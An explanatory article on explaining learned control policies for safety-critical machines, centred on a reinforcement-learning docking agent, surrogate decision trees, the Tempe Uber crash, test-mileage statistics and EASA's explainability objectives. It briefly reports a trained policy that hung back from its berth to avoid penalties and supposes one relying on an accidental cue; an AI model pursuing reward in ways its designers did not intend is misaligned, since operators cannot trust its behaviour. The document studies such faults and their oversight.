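# Explaining learned controllers in safety-critical robots: what assurance bodies ask for and what surrogate models can show

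## What is a learned control policy, and what does it mean to explain one?

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. For example, a ship's positioning system reads the vessel's position and heading and sets its thrusters. Engineers have traditionally written controllers as formulas. Over the past decade, researchers have also trained neural networks to control walking robots, robotic hands and, mostly in simulation, ships. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, and a training program sets the numbers in it. Such a network can steer well even if nobody can tell from those numbers why it made a particular turn.

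That is a problem for assurance bodies, the organisations that judge whether a system is safe enough to use. Examples are aviation authorities and ship classification societies, which set technical rules for ships and survey vessels against them. If a system passes, the assurance body issues a certificate, a formal statement that a particular design meets particular requirements under stated conditions. Developers often present their side in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One proposal for bringing neural controllers into this process is to train a second, simpler model to imitate the network and inspect that model instead.

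### State, action, reward and return

The state is the list of numbers that describes the machine's situation at one moment. The action is the list of commands it carries out next. A policy is the function that maps the state to the action, *a* = π(*s*). "Policy" is the machine-learning term for what engineers call a controller.

In reinforcement learning, a program improves a policy by trial and error. After each step it receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened, and the return is the total reward over one run. The learning is "deep" when the policy is a neural network with several layers. Training usually counts later rewards for less, so the quantity it maximises is

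*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

with γ slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, the value for the docking controller described below, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one.

### A controller that an engineer wrote

Bitar, Martinsen and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Planning and Control for Automatic Docking of ASVs with Full-Scale Experiments*, describe a controller of the traditional kind. (An ASV is an autonomous surface vehicle.) In October 2019 they used it to dock *milliAmpere*, a five-metre experimental passenger ferry, in Trondheim, Norway. Every ten seconds a planner computes a collision-free path to the quay, and a tracking controller, running ten times a second, keeps the ferry on it. The tracking controller is a PID controller (for proportional, integral, derivative), which adds up three corrections:

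force = −(K_P × error + K_I × accumulated error + K_D × rate of change of error)

The controller also adds the force needed for the planned motion, calculated from a model of the hull. It corrects north–south position, east–west position and heading, so it has nine gains. For those three quantities in order, the proportional gains are 100, 100 and 200, the integral gains are 10, 10 and 20, and the derivative gains are 1,000, 1,000 and 1,500. If the ferry is one metre too far north, the proportional part applies a southward force of 100 newtons.

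Bitar and colleagues use this arrangement because the planner ignores drift and modelling errors, so feedback has to correct for them. The planner also runs too seldom to stabilise the ferry, and when it fails to find a path, the tracking controller is still available. They give no reason for 100 rather than 80. When the ferry's heading strayed from the plan at higher speeds, they blamed the hull's lack of heading stability and poor tuning of the tracking controller, and listed better tuning as future work.

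A readable controller has a short list of numbers, each with a unit and a function, so an engineer can suspect one of them and change it, even though not every number comes with a justification. *Development of a Hybrid Simulation and Experiment Test Platform* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes a ship-positioning rig designed for this kind of adjustment. Engineers can change the gains while the program runs, and can use gains tuned in simulation as the starting point for a 1:50 model tanker in a basin.

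### The docking controller

A learned controller, by comparison, steers a simulated vessel in Trondheim harbour. Ella-Lovise Rørvik trained it for her 2020 master's thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, and Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2021) later tried to explain it in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*. The controller has to bring the vessel from up to 400 metres away to a fixed berthing point at the quay and hold it there, but does not have to tie it up. The vessel has two swivelling thrusters, called azimuth thrusters, at the stern and a tunnel thruster across the bow that pushes only sideways.

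| | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | x̃, ỹ | Distance to the berthing point along and across the vessel's own axis |
| | ψ̃ | Difference between the heading and the desired heading |
| | u, v, r | Forward speed, sideways speed, rate of turn |
| | l | Contact flag: 1 if the vessel has touched an obstacle, otherwise 0 |
| | d_obs, ψ̃_obs | Distance and direction to the closest obstacle |
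| Outputs | f₁, f₂ | Force of the two azimuth thrusters, −70 to 100 kilonewtons |
| | α₁, α₂ | Angle of the two azimuth thrusters, −90 to 90 degrees |
| | f₃ | Force of the tunnel thruster, −50 to 50 kilonewtons |

Between the nine inputs and the five outputs lie two hidden layers of 400 units each:

*h*₁ = max(0, W₁*s* + *b*₁)
*h*₂ = max(0, W₂*h*₁ + *b*₂)
*a* = tanh(W₃*h*₂ + *b*₃)

Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (its bias), and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The tanh function maps the five outputs to values between −1 and 1, which are then scaled to kilonewtons and degrees.

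Rørvik used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a training algorithm that limits how much any one batch of experience can change the policy. She trained the policy in stages, starting with holding position near a point and ending with the full approach. It settled after about 6 million interactions, each consisting of a state, an action and a reward. A run lasts at most 2,500 steps, so training included at least 2,400 docking attempts. PPO learned without a model of the vessel. The simulator models the vessel as a rigid body moving in the horizontal plane with no external forces, which makes docking much easier than in a real harbour.

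The designer chose the reward. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, list its terms: up to 2.5 points a step for being close to the berthing point, up to 2.5 for the right heading once the vessel is near, a penalty for nearing an obstacle, and a loss of 600 points for touching one, which also ends the run. Because the quay is an obstacle, the penalties made the vessel hang back from its berth, so the designer added a term to reward it for closing the distance. The reward doesn't include the international collision regulations or harbour speed limits, so there is no reason to expect the controller to respect either.

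The ferry's planner also uses a written score, in which heading error has a weight of 20 and sideways speed a weight of 10. It solves its problem again every ten seconds, with the vessel model and the harbour edges written out as constraints that an engineer can check. Reinforcement learning instead solves the problem once, over millions of training steps, and produces only the policy's learned weights.

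### Reading the parameters

The weights and biases are easy to count:

- inputs to first hidden layer: 9 × 400 + 400 = 4,000
- first to second hidden layer: 400 × 400 + 400 = 160,400
- second hidden layer to outputs: 400 × 5 + 5 = 2,005

That makes 166,405 numbers, and anyone with the file can read all of them. Working out by hand what the controller does in one state takes 165,600 multiplications. At one per second, that is 46 hours of continuous work for a single set of five commands, and a typical docking takes about 800 steps. The calculation only reproduces the commands the computer already supplied, without explaining why the controller produces them.

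Reading the weights one at a time explains the network no better. In the ferry's controller, the number 100 means newtons per metre wherever the ferry is. But a weight between the network's hidden layers affects the output only when the units at both ends of it are active, and the set of active units among the 800 changes with the state. The four hundred weights on the contact flag multiply a zero while the vessel touches nothing, so even a large one would not affect its steering during that time. Different arrangements of the weights can also produce the same behaviour. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, rearranges the weights but leaves the output exactly the same. The survey *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) treats the lack of a unique solution as a handicap to transparency in deep models generally.

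### Transparent, interpretable, explained

Interpretability has no settled definition. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objected that papers called their models interpretable without defining the term. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined.

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, draw the most usable distinctions between transparency, interpretability and explainability. A model is transparent if a person can understand it by itself. Interpretability is the degree to which a model makes sense to a human observer, which they treat as nearly the same property as transparency. Explainability requires producing details or reasons that make the model's functioning clear to a given audience. Their definition includes the audience, so a chart that explains a thruster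 command to a developer may explain nothing to a ship's officer. An explanation in this sense is also separate from the model and can be wrong about it.

A local explanation covers one output, such as why the port thruster is at 60 kilonewtons now. It often takes the form of feature attribution, which assigns each input a number for how much it contributed. A global explanation covers the policy's behaviour across all states. An explanation can also cover a group of similar states, but a local explanation may not hold even for a slightly different state. Lipton gives the example of heat maps marking the pixels that matter most to an image classifier, where moving by a single pixel can produce a very different map.

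Explanations also differ in when they are produced. Some models, like the ferry's nine gains, are readable by design. For other models, people build an explanation after training, which the literature calls post-hoc. This approach is attractive because the network stays unchanged and loses no performance. Lipton warns that a method tuned to satisfy its audience can produce plausible but misleading explanations. He adds that people also explain themselves after the fact, and that they may decide by a different process from the one they use to explain.

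### Three grades of transparency

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues divide transparent models into three grades, adapting a scheme of Lipton's. A model is simulatable if a person can follow all of it and work out its output. It is decomposable if a person can understand each input, parameter and calculation, even if there are too many to take in together. It is algorithmically transparent if a person can analyse it with mathematical methods. In their version, every simulatable model is also decomposable, and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent.

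A model's transparency depends more on its size than on its type. A decision tree reaches its output through a sequence of yes-or-no tests on the inputs. It is simulatable when it is small but only decomposable, the lower grade, when it is large. The first tree that Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas grew to imitate the docking controller has 681 endpoints, so it is only decomposable. A neural network with a single unit counts as simulatable, and Lipton says that a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

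Barredo Arrieta and colleagues judge that networks with several layers fail all three grades. Two of those verdicts seem right for the docking controller. Nobody can follow its 166,405 parameters, and although its inputs are ordinary quantities such as metres and degrees, its hidden units stand for nothing that anyone has named. The verdict on algorithmic transparency is less certain because authors define the term differently. Lipton applied it to the training procedure, since one can prove that training reaches a unique solution for a linear model but not for a deep network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* applies it to models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open, and the docking network would pass that test because every multiplication is recorded. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues require that a model can be fully explored using mathematics, which for a network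 depends on its size and the tools available. The disagreement matters in practice because a proof that a vessel never strikes the quay requires only mathematical analysis, and a computer can check a property of a model that nobody can follow.

Lipton also observes that people have none of these forms of transparency. Harbour pilots hold licences all the same.

### What a surrogate is for

A surrogate model is a simpler model trained to imitate a more complex one. The usual method is to run the network, record the states and the actions it produced, and fit the simpler model to those pairs. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues classify it as "explanation by simplification". A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the original's over a stated set of states.

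People want surrogates for three different jobs, and fidelity plays a different part in each.

The surrogate can run alongside the network and explain its commands while the network continues to steer. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas use their tree in this way. A poor copy does not endanger the vessel directly, because it does not steer, but it explains commands that the network did not give.

A surrogate model can also replace the network and control the thrusters itself. Gjærum and colleagues consider this for their improved trees. The attributions would then be correct by construction, because they would come from the model that steers the vessel. They do not recommend the replacement yet, as the network still docks better. Once the surrogate is in control, safety depends on how well it steers rather than on how closely it resembles the network.

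A surrogate can also monitor the network, with disagreement between the two treated as a warning sign. Gjærum and colleagues found that their tree and the network disagreed most clearly in runs where the network failed, and they suggest that such disagreement might be used to alert a human overseer. Another possible cause they give is that the tree had too little data from those states. Such an alarm is useful only if it goes off mainly when the network is in trouble, and high average fidelity does not establish that.

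## Why do developers, operators and certifiers want controllers they can inspect?

A surrogate takes time to build and more time to check. Developers, operators and certifiers still have reasons to want one, but the evidence for those reasons varies widely and is weakest for the claim that inspection saves money.

### The economic case

A team whose docking network strays doesn't have a short list of gains to check, as the ferry's engineers did. It can change the reward or the training scenarios, retrain the network and see whether the fault has gone. For Rørvik's controller, each attempt could take another 6 million interactions, and the new network may have faults that the old one lacked. An explanation that identified the input that caused the error would presumably reduce the number of attempts.

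Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI* (2026) describes a service that turns traffic law into machine-readable rules and checks a vehicle's decisions against them in simulation. The service comes from Ignite by Forvia Hella, a car-software venture, and Oxford Semantic Technologies, a Samsung-owned software firm. Ignite's chief technology officer says it shortens development because engineers don't have to code as many of each market's rules by hand. He gives no figure, and his company sells the service. The saving he describes comes from reusing rules rather than from understanding a network. A rule checker can detect that a car crossed a solid line without explaining why the network steered it there.

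Cheaper re-approval is another possible saving. DNV (2023), the Norwegian assurance company that also classifies ships, warned that when a system keeps learning in service, every new data point could invalidate a certificate that normally lasts three to five years. The docking controller's weights stay fixed after training, so this problem would arise only if someone retrained it. DNV proposes repeating the assurance whenever the system changes, and dividing it into modular claims so that each supplier assures its own part. If a change to one part left the claims about the other parts valid, re-approval should cost less, but DNV doesn't estimate the saving.

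Readable models can also need less computation. One pass through the docking network takes 165,600 multiplications, while a tree with 681 endpoints, each holding a linear formula for every output, needs a chain of comparisons and then 45 multiplications. However, a small embedded processor can run the network at ten commands a second, the rate of the ferry's tracking controller. This takes fewer than 2 million multiplications a second and about two-thirds of a megabyte for the weights. The saving matters more for networks that process camera images, which can have many millions of parameters.

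Lawyers want to know who is at fault. Route Fifty's *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* (2022) draws on Donoghue v Stevenson, the British case about a decomposing snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer had to run a safe bottling process, but did not have to predict how snails would behave. By the same logic, a developer who cannot foresee everything a car will do still has to manage risk, test and audit properly. Under that standard, test records may matter more in court than an explanation of a single steering command. The research plan *Explanations for Lawyers* proposes to find out which kinds of explanation litigation needs, so that question still seems to be open.

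In *Rethinking Explanations through the Law*, a doctoral thesis on driverless cars in the European Union, Sanchi (2026) wants the law to support a transition to explainable driving. He warns that regulatory gaps could otherwise leave vehicles "opaque, dangerous and unpredictable". But an opaque controller may rarely crash, and the accident described below shows that a rule anyone can read may still be dangerous.

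Insurers can learn a lot about a system's safety without inspecting its software, because they can count crashes and claims. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports on a study of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of US motor insurers. Over 50 million driverless miles, the institute found 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. A new type of autonomous ship has no such record, so an explanation of its controller might be more useful to its insurer.

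Buyers may also want controllers they can inspect. DNV says its customers often struggle to show others that their AI systems are trustworthy, but DNV sells help with this problem. It doesn't report how many sales fell through because a buyer couldn't inspect a controller. Each part of the economic case is plausible but so far only asserted.

### Faults that tests can miss

Inspection matters for safety because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, which may not be what the designer intended. The docking vessel that stayed away from its berth to avoid penalties is a mild example. That fault was obvious without looking inside the network, because the vessel failed to dock.

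Reliance on an accidental cue is harder to spot, since the controller behaves well as long as the cue is present. In an invented example, the closest obstacle near the berth during training was always the quay, and always on the same side. The policy could learn to decide which way to turn from the direction of the closest obstacle. It would pass every test in that harbour until another boat moored opposite the quay, and then turn the wrong way. If a feature attribution assigned this input a large share of the final turn, an engineer would have a reason to add a moored boat to the tests. The attribution wouldn't prove that anything was wrong, since a sound controller also has to respond to obstacles.

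An operator needs enough warning to take over. If nobody takes over in time, investigators need a record of what the machine was doing. Both needs arose in one well-documented crash.

### How investigators explained the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo with Uber's own automated driving system, was travelling at 45 miles per hour. An operator was in the driver's seat to intervene in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Two articles on the investigation, *Blind Spot* and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*,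 add details of the software.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | Radar picks up the pedestrian, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | The label keeps changing, among vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent and that its permitted braking cannot prevent it |
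| 1.2 to 0.2 | A feature called action suppression holds back any planned braking |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour |

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 100 metres away. That was early enough to stop, since hard braking on a dry road stops a car from 45 miles per hour in roughly 30 metres. Streetsblog's *Report: Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) quotes the investigators as saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Because she was not at a crosswalk, the software did not class her as a pedestrian. It tried other labels, and each time the label changed, it restarted tracking and discarded her earlier positions. It needed those positions to calculate that she was walking into the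 car's lane, so it predicted no conflict and had no trigger for braking.

Two rules that Uber's engineers had written then made the situation more dangerous, although each is simple enough to state in a sentence. The first, action suppression, was meant to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms, and it used up a full second of the 1.2 seconds that remained. The second ruled out emergency braking when it could only soften a crash rather than avoid it.

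This explanation came from the car's recorded data and knowledge of its design, and did not require anyone to interpret a network's weights. Uber's system passed labels such as "bicycle" from one stage to the next, so its log contained intermediate results that a person could read. The docking controller has no such intermediate stage, so an investigator could use its log to reproduce every command but could not see a mistake like this one in it. The Tempe case is therefore a good argument for logging and readable intermediate results, but it supports interpretable networks only indirectly, where a network has replaced the stages that produce those results.

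The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had failed to manage the known limits of its software. Its six recommendations concern safety self-assessments, state permits for testing and a safety management system at Uber. It did not recommend explainable software. In a thread on a safety engineers' mailing list, *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a commenter signing as PBL argued that ordinary hazard identification should have caught the faulty object categories. That analysis requires a list of the categories and someone to check which road users it omits.

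US law also bars NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. A court hearing such a suit would need someone else to explain the software, and developers have an interest in being able to do so.

### Do explanations improve understanding and trust?

The Tempe operator had stopped paying attention, which the NTSB called a typical effect of automation complacency. Explanations might reduce complacency if they kept people informed, or increase it if they reassured people too much. *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust* (Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf, 2025) reviews 25 studies of explanations in autonomous vehicles for lessons that ship designers could use. In most of them, people experienced simulated or filmed driving with and without explanations and then answered questionnaires.

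| Outcome | Studies | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 14 | Significant rise in 5; rise that depended on timing or perceived risk in 2; non-significant rise in 6; no effect in 1 |
| Preference for the technology | 7 | Significant rise in 4; non-significant rise in 2; no effect in 1 |
| Understanding | 6 | Rise in all 6 |
| Anxiety | 5 | Significant fall in 4; non-significant rise in 1 |

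Better understanding looks like the clearest benefit, but five of those six studies used questionnaires that their own researchers had devised, and one had no significance test. Half of the 14 studies on trust found no significant effect. None found that trust fell, but many were too small to detect a modest change in either direction. The median sample was 40 people, and one of the trust studies had eight participants and no significance test.

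Even if explanations reliably raised trust, that would be good only if the vehicle deserved it. The outcomes in the table measure how people felt about a vehicle and how well they thought they understood it. To show that trust was warranted, a study would have to vary the vehicle's reliability and check whether trust rose and fell with it. Otherwise, a fluent but wrong explanation could score as well as a correct one, which is the danger Lipton warned of.

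Two experiments in the review measured behaviour, with contrasting results. Petersen and colleagues tracked people's eyes in a driving simulator and found that those who received explanations watched the road less and did better on a second task. The experimenters took reduced monitoring as a sign of trust, but in a safety operator like the one in Tempe, it would be a safety risk. Liu and colleagues found that people who were told about the limits of the automation reacted faster and steered more safely when it failed to act. The comparison is loose because the experiments differed in more than the explanations, but it suggests that an operator may gain more from hearing where a controller is unreliable than from hearing reasons for what it is doing.

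Ranjan and colleagues found a lack of validation that explanations build trust in practice on ships, but they expect the findings from cars to carry over. This assumption is a reasonable starting point for passengers, but less obviously so for a ship's officer who has to decide whether to take the controls.

### Tracing a requirement to the code

Certifiers expect conventional safety software to follow standards such as DO-178C for aircraft and IEC 61508 for industrial control systems. Broadly, developers link each requirement to its design, code and tests, so that a reviewer can trace a requirement to its code or a line of code back to the requirement it serves. Developers have to justify or remove code that serves no requirement, because it may produce behaviour that nobody asked for.

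Suppose a certifier tried this on the docking controller, starting from the requirement that the vessel must not touch the quay.

1. **From requirement to design.** An engineer writing conventional software would break the requirement into smaller ones, for example a speed limit of 0.5 metres per second within 20 metres of an obstacle. For the learned controller, the designer turned it into a loss of 600 points. A vessel that collects the full 5 points a step for position and heading earns that much in 120 steps. Training therefore discourages contact with the quay but doesn't forbid it.
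2. **From design to code.** The engineer would write a line that compares the speed with 0.5. The network's code consists of three formulas, and a network that rammed the quay every time could have exactly the same three. The behaviour comes from the weights, and nobody can point to the ones that limit the speed.
3. **From code back to requirement.** A reviewer can ask what a line of code is for. The question has no useful answer for a single weight, so the reviewer cannot find unintended behaviour by looking for parts without a purpose.
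4. **From code to tests.** DO-178C also asks how much of the code the tests exercise, with stricter measures for more critical software. One docking run executes every line of the network's code. A few more might switch each of the 800 hidden units on and off at least once. But the behaviour depends on which units are active together, and the number of possible combinations is far too large to test. Full coverage would be easy to achieve and would say very little.
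5. **After a change.** If the speed limit drops to 0.3, the links show the engineer which lines to edit and which tests to repeat. Retraining the network can alter all 166,405 numbers, which puts every earlier test result in doubt.

Part of the method still applies to a learned controller. Developers can trace the code that trains and runs the network, and anyone can run the controller and count how often the vessel touches the quay.

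A readable surrogate would solve only part of the problem. A reviewer could go through the docking tree's 681 endpoints and check whether each command makes sense, which would recover much of step 3. But an algorithm built the tree from the network's outputs, so no endpoint can be traced to a requirement. Traditional controllers aren't perfectly traceable at this level either, since Bitar and colleagues gave no reasons for the values of the ferry's gains.

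### How much testing would be enough?

If nobody can trace the controller, a developer might hope to make up for it with more testing. For rare failures, the amount needed is enormous. Suppose failures occur independently at a rate *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which for small *r* is very close to e^(−*rn*). To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *r*, the tester needs a run so long that a vehicle failing at rate *r* would complete it cleanly with a probability of only 1 − *C*:

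e^(−*rn*) = 1 − *C*, so *n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is below the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing −ln(0.05), about 3, by that rate gives 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles.

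For a target of one failure per billion hours, the scale used for the most critical aircraft systems, the same formula gives about 3 billion hours. A thousand machines running nonstop would need about 340 years to accumulate that many.

Bounding the rate of a common failure takes much less test driving. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a vehicle does no worse. Kalra and Paddock treat such figures as a theoretical lower bound, because the calculation assumes a vehicle that never fails and real vehicles will injure people during testing. They concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety, for either injuries or deaths.

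### What fleets have driven, and what an update does to it

When Kalra and Paddock were writing, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Google's project, now Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports growth of about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million miles in early July.

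That doesn't complete the test, because the formula assumes no deaths. *Data*, a 2026 article on a Tucson news site, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. Nothing in that account suggests Waymo's software was to blame, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which one driver did nothing wrong. With one death instead of none, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, and Waymo advises against using it. According to Clubic, the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

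The evidence is much stronger for less rare harm. Waymo's figures imply that its vehicles had about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, while human drivers in the same areas would have had about 58. Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used public crash reports and the data can be downloaded. The IIHS study also generally found that Waymo did better than human drivers, although its overall crash rate in Austin was 4 percent higher than theirs. Some of the advantage may come from the vehicles. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, and that the comparison may therefore largely show the benefit of automatic emergency braking.

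The mileage argument also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a mailing-list discussion quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo's total, however, combines miles from successive software releases in a growing service area. For a single release to reach 275 million miles without a death, the whole fleet would have to run it unchanged for about sixteen months.

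Suppose instead that Waymo released new software every month, so that each version covered about 17 million miles. A month without a death would show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the version's death rate was below 18 per 100 million miles, which is more than sixteen times the human average. Injury crashes would be more informative. At Waymo's current rate, the fleet would have about 11 in the month, compared with about 63 for human drivers over the same distance. A version that had lost most of that advantage would soon be detectable, but only after it had carried passengers. Waymo assesses each release candidate under its safety framework before approving it, and uses the road data as a check afterwards.

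Miles logged before an update still count as evidence afterwards, but how much they count depends on how similar the new version is to the old one, which the developer has to show. An engineer who changes the ferry's heading gain can show that the formulas for the other two corrections are the same as before, but the developer of a retrained network has to compare the two versions' behaviour over a very large number of states. A readable model of each version might show a certifier where they differ and which tests to repeat. If the models weren't accurate enough to pick up a difference, though, the certifier would accept old evidence for a controller that no longer behaves the same way.

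## What do the rules for aircraft and ships require?

Regulators use "transparency" and "explainability" for at least five kinds of information, and only one of them depends on understanding the network.

| Kind | What it provides | Example for the docking controller |
|---|---|---|
| Development documents | An account of how the developer built and tested the system | The reward terms, the training stages, the absence of wind from the simulator |
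| Traceability | Links between requirements, design, code and tests | A path from "never touch the quay" to whatever enforces it |
| Recorded data | A log of what the system did in service | Nine inputs and five commands at every step |
| Operator information | What the person in charge needs to use the system or take over from it | The conditions in which the controller works, and a warning when the vessel leaves them |
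| Model insight | How the model gets from its inputs to its outputs | Why the port thruster is at 60 kilonewtons |

A developer can supply the development documents, the recorded data and most of the operator information without knowing what any hidden unit does. Requirements can't be traced to individual weights, so a regulator has to accept something other than traceability there. A surrogate mainly offers insight into the learned model.

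### EASA's Concept Paper

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft designs in the EU. Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, from March 2024, contains 19 objectives on explainability. EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. EXP-01 to EXP-09 are for developers, certifiers and investigators, and EXP-10 to EXP-19 are for end users such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

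The Concept Paper isn't binding. It gives applicants, the companies seeking approval, an early view of what EASA may expect, and its objectives state what an applicant "should" do. EASA may still refer to these objectives in a particular project's certification review item, which records how EASA and the applicant will handle a specific issue.

EASA puts explanation after evidence that the model works. That evidence comes from learning assurance, the planned steps by which a developer shows that the trained model meets its requirements, works on data it has not seen and stays robust. Without this evidence, EASA considers explainability impractical. It still expects developers to work from system-level requirements, but it has already relaxed traceability for the learned parts, which is where the docking network would fail it. For those parts, EASA accepts different methods that concentrate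 on whether the data are correct and complete.

### Objectives for developers and investigators

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Kind of transparency |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List the people other than end users who need explanations, with their roles and expertise | Development documents |
| EXP-02 | Describe what each group needs explained | Development documents, model insight |
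| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods that meet those needs | Model insight |
| EXP-04 | Have the system indicate how much confidence its output deserves | Operator information |
| EXP-05 to EXP-07 | Have it monitor whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within specified limits | Operator information |
| EXP-08 and EXP-09 | Record the monitoring results and the data needed to explain behaviour afterwards | Recorded data |

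Only EXP-02 and EXP-03 call for insight into the model. The explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviours. A feature attribution that leads an engineer to test the docking controller with a moored boat would serve the last aim.

EASA lists methods for explaining a whole model, such as visualising a network's filters or finding the inputs that activate it most. For single outputs, it lists heat maps, visualised activations and local approximation, which fits a simple model around one input. EASA calls the list illustrative because it applies mainly to networks that process images, and expects research to produce better methods. EXP-03 sets no minimum accuracy for an explanation.

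The monitoring objectives are more concrete, though not always easy to meet. Under EXP-05, the system should check both the ranges and the distribution of its inputs against the operational design domain, the conditions in which its performance is guaranteed. For example, a docking vessel's sideways speed and distance from the quay might each be normal, but in a combination that never occurred in training. Wind would be harder to detect because it is not among the controller's nine inputs. A monitor limited to those inputs could detect wind only through its effect on the vessel's motion, so the developer would need a wind sensor to monitor it directly, even though the controller doesn't use one.

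Meeting EXP-04 would also require adding a measure of confidence, since the docking network outputs only five commands. Disagreement between the network and its surrogate tree could serve as that measure, but EASA wants the indication to be based on measurements or a quantified uncertainty, so the developer would first have to measure how well disagreement predicts poor docking.

EASA says that data recording should start automatically, no later than the system does, and continue for as long as the system operates. The operator's safety staff and the developer should be able to use the data to spot deviations and trends. Accident investigators should be able to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs and find out when communication between the system and its user broke down, which may require recordings of voices or of the user's workstation. On an aircraft, the data should be in a crashworthy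 memory that investigators can locate and read after an accident.

Logging a controller with so few inputs takes little storage. Fourteen four-byte numbers, recorded ten times a second, come to about 2 megabytes an hour. Such a log would be enough to reconstruct the sequence, but it would lack the readable intermediate results that investigators had in Tempe.

### Objectives for pilots and other users

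How much explanation a user needs depends on how much authority the system has. EASA sorts systems into levels:

| Level | What the system does | Explanation for the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what the user perceives, for example by highlighting other traffic | No more than existing systems give |
| 1B | Helps the user to choose, for example among diversion routes | Enough to support the user's decision |
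| 2A and 2B | Chooses and carries out actions while the user oversees it and can override it | Enough to work with the system |
| 3A | Acts on its own while a user can step in when needed | Enough to decide when to override |
| 3B | Acts with no user involved | None, because there is no user |

If this scheme applied to ships, the docking controller would be at Level 2 if an officer watched throughout and at Level 3B if nobody was in charge of the approach. Explanations for the officer would disappear at Level 3B, where the machine has the most authority, but developers and investigators would still need theirs. EASA anticipates development explainability at all three levels and expects to scale it mainly by how critical the system is.

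Issue 2 covers only Levels 1 and 2. For each relevant output, the applicant should determine whether the user needs an explanation (EXP-10), present it clearly (EXP-11) and make it useful for judging whether the system's action is appropriate (EXP-12). EASA suggests that an explanation might include the goal of the action, the assumptions behind the training, the usual reasoning, the circumstances the system took into account, any trade-offs and the sources of its data. The designer could supply several of these in advance, but the reasoning and circumstances behind a particular action are harder to supply because they depend on how the model used its inputs. EASA's description of "usual reasoning" includes the weight given to each factor, which feature attribution is meant to measure.

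EXP-13 to EXP-16 cover how detailed explanations should be and when users should get them. An experienced pilot may need less detail than a novice, and users should be able to ask for more. If a system is about to lower the undercarriage, the crew should know beforehand, because the aircraft will handle differently. But in a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in explaining the action as it happens. Users can also learn during training how the system usually behaves, and work out an explanation for themselves later. Simulator training might therefore help a ship's officer more than a bar chart displayed on the bridge.

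Under EXP-17, the objective that matters most for surrogates, the applicant should ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA gives no anticipated means of showing this, although it does for most of the neighbouring objectives. For a tree that explains the docking network, the evidence would have to include the tree's fidelity to the network in the states that officers meet, especially those where they might take over.

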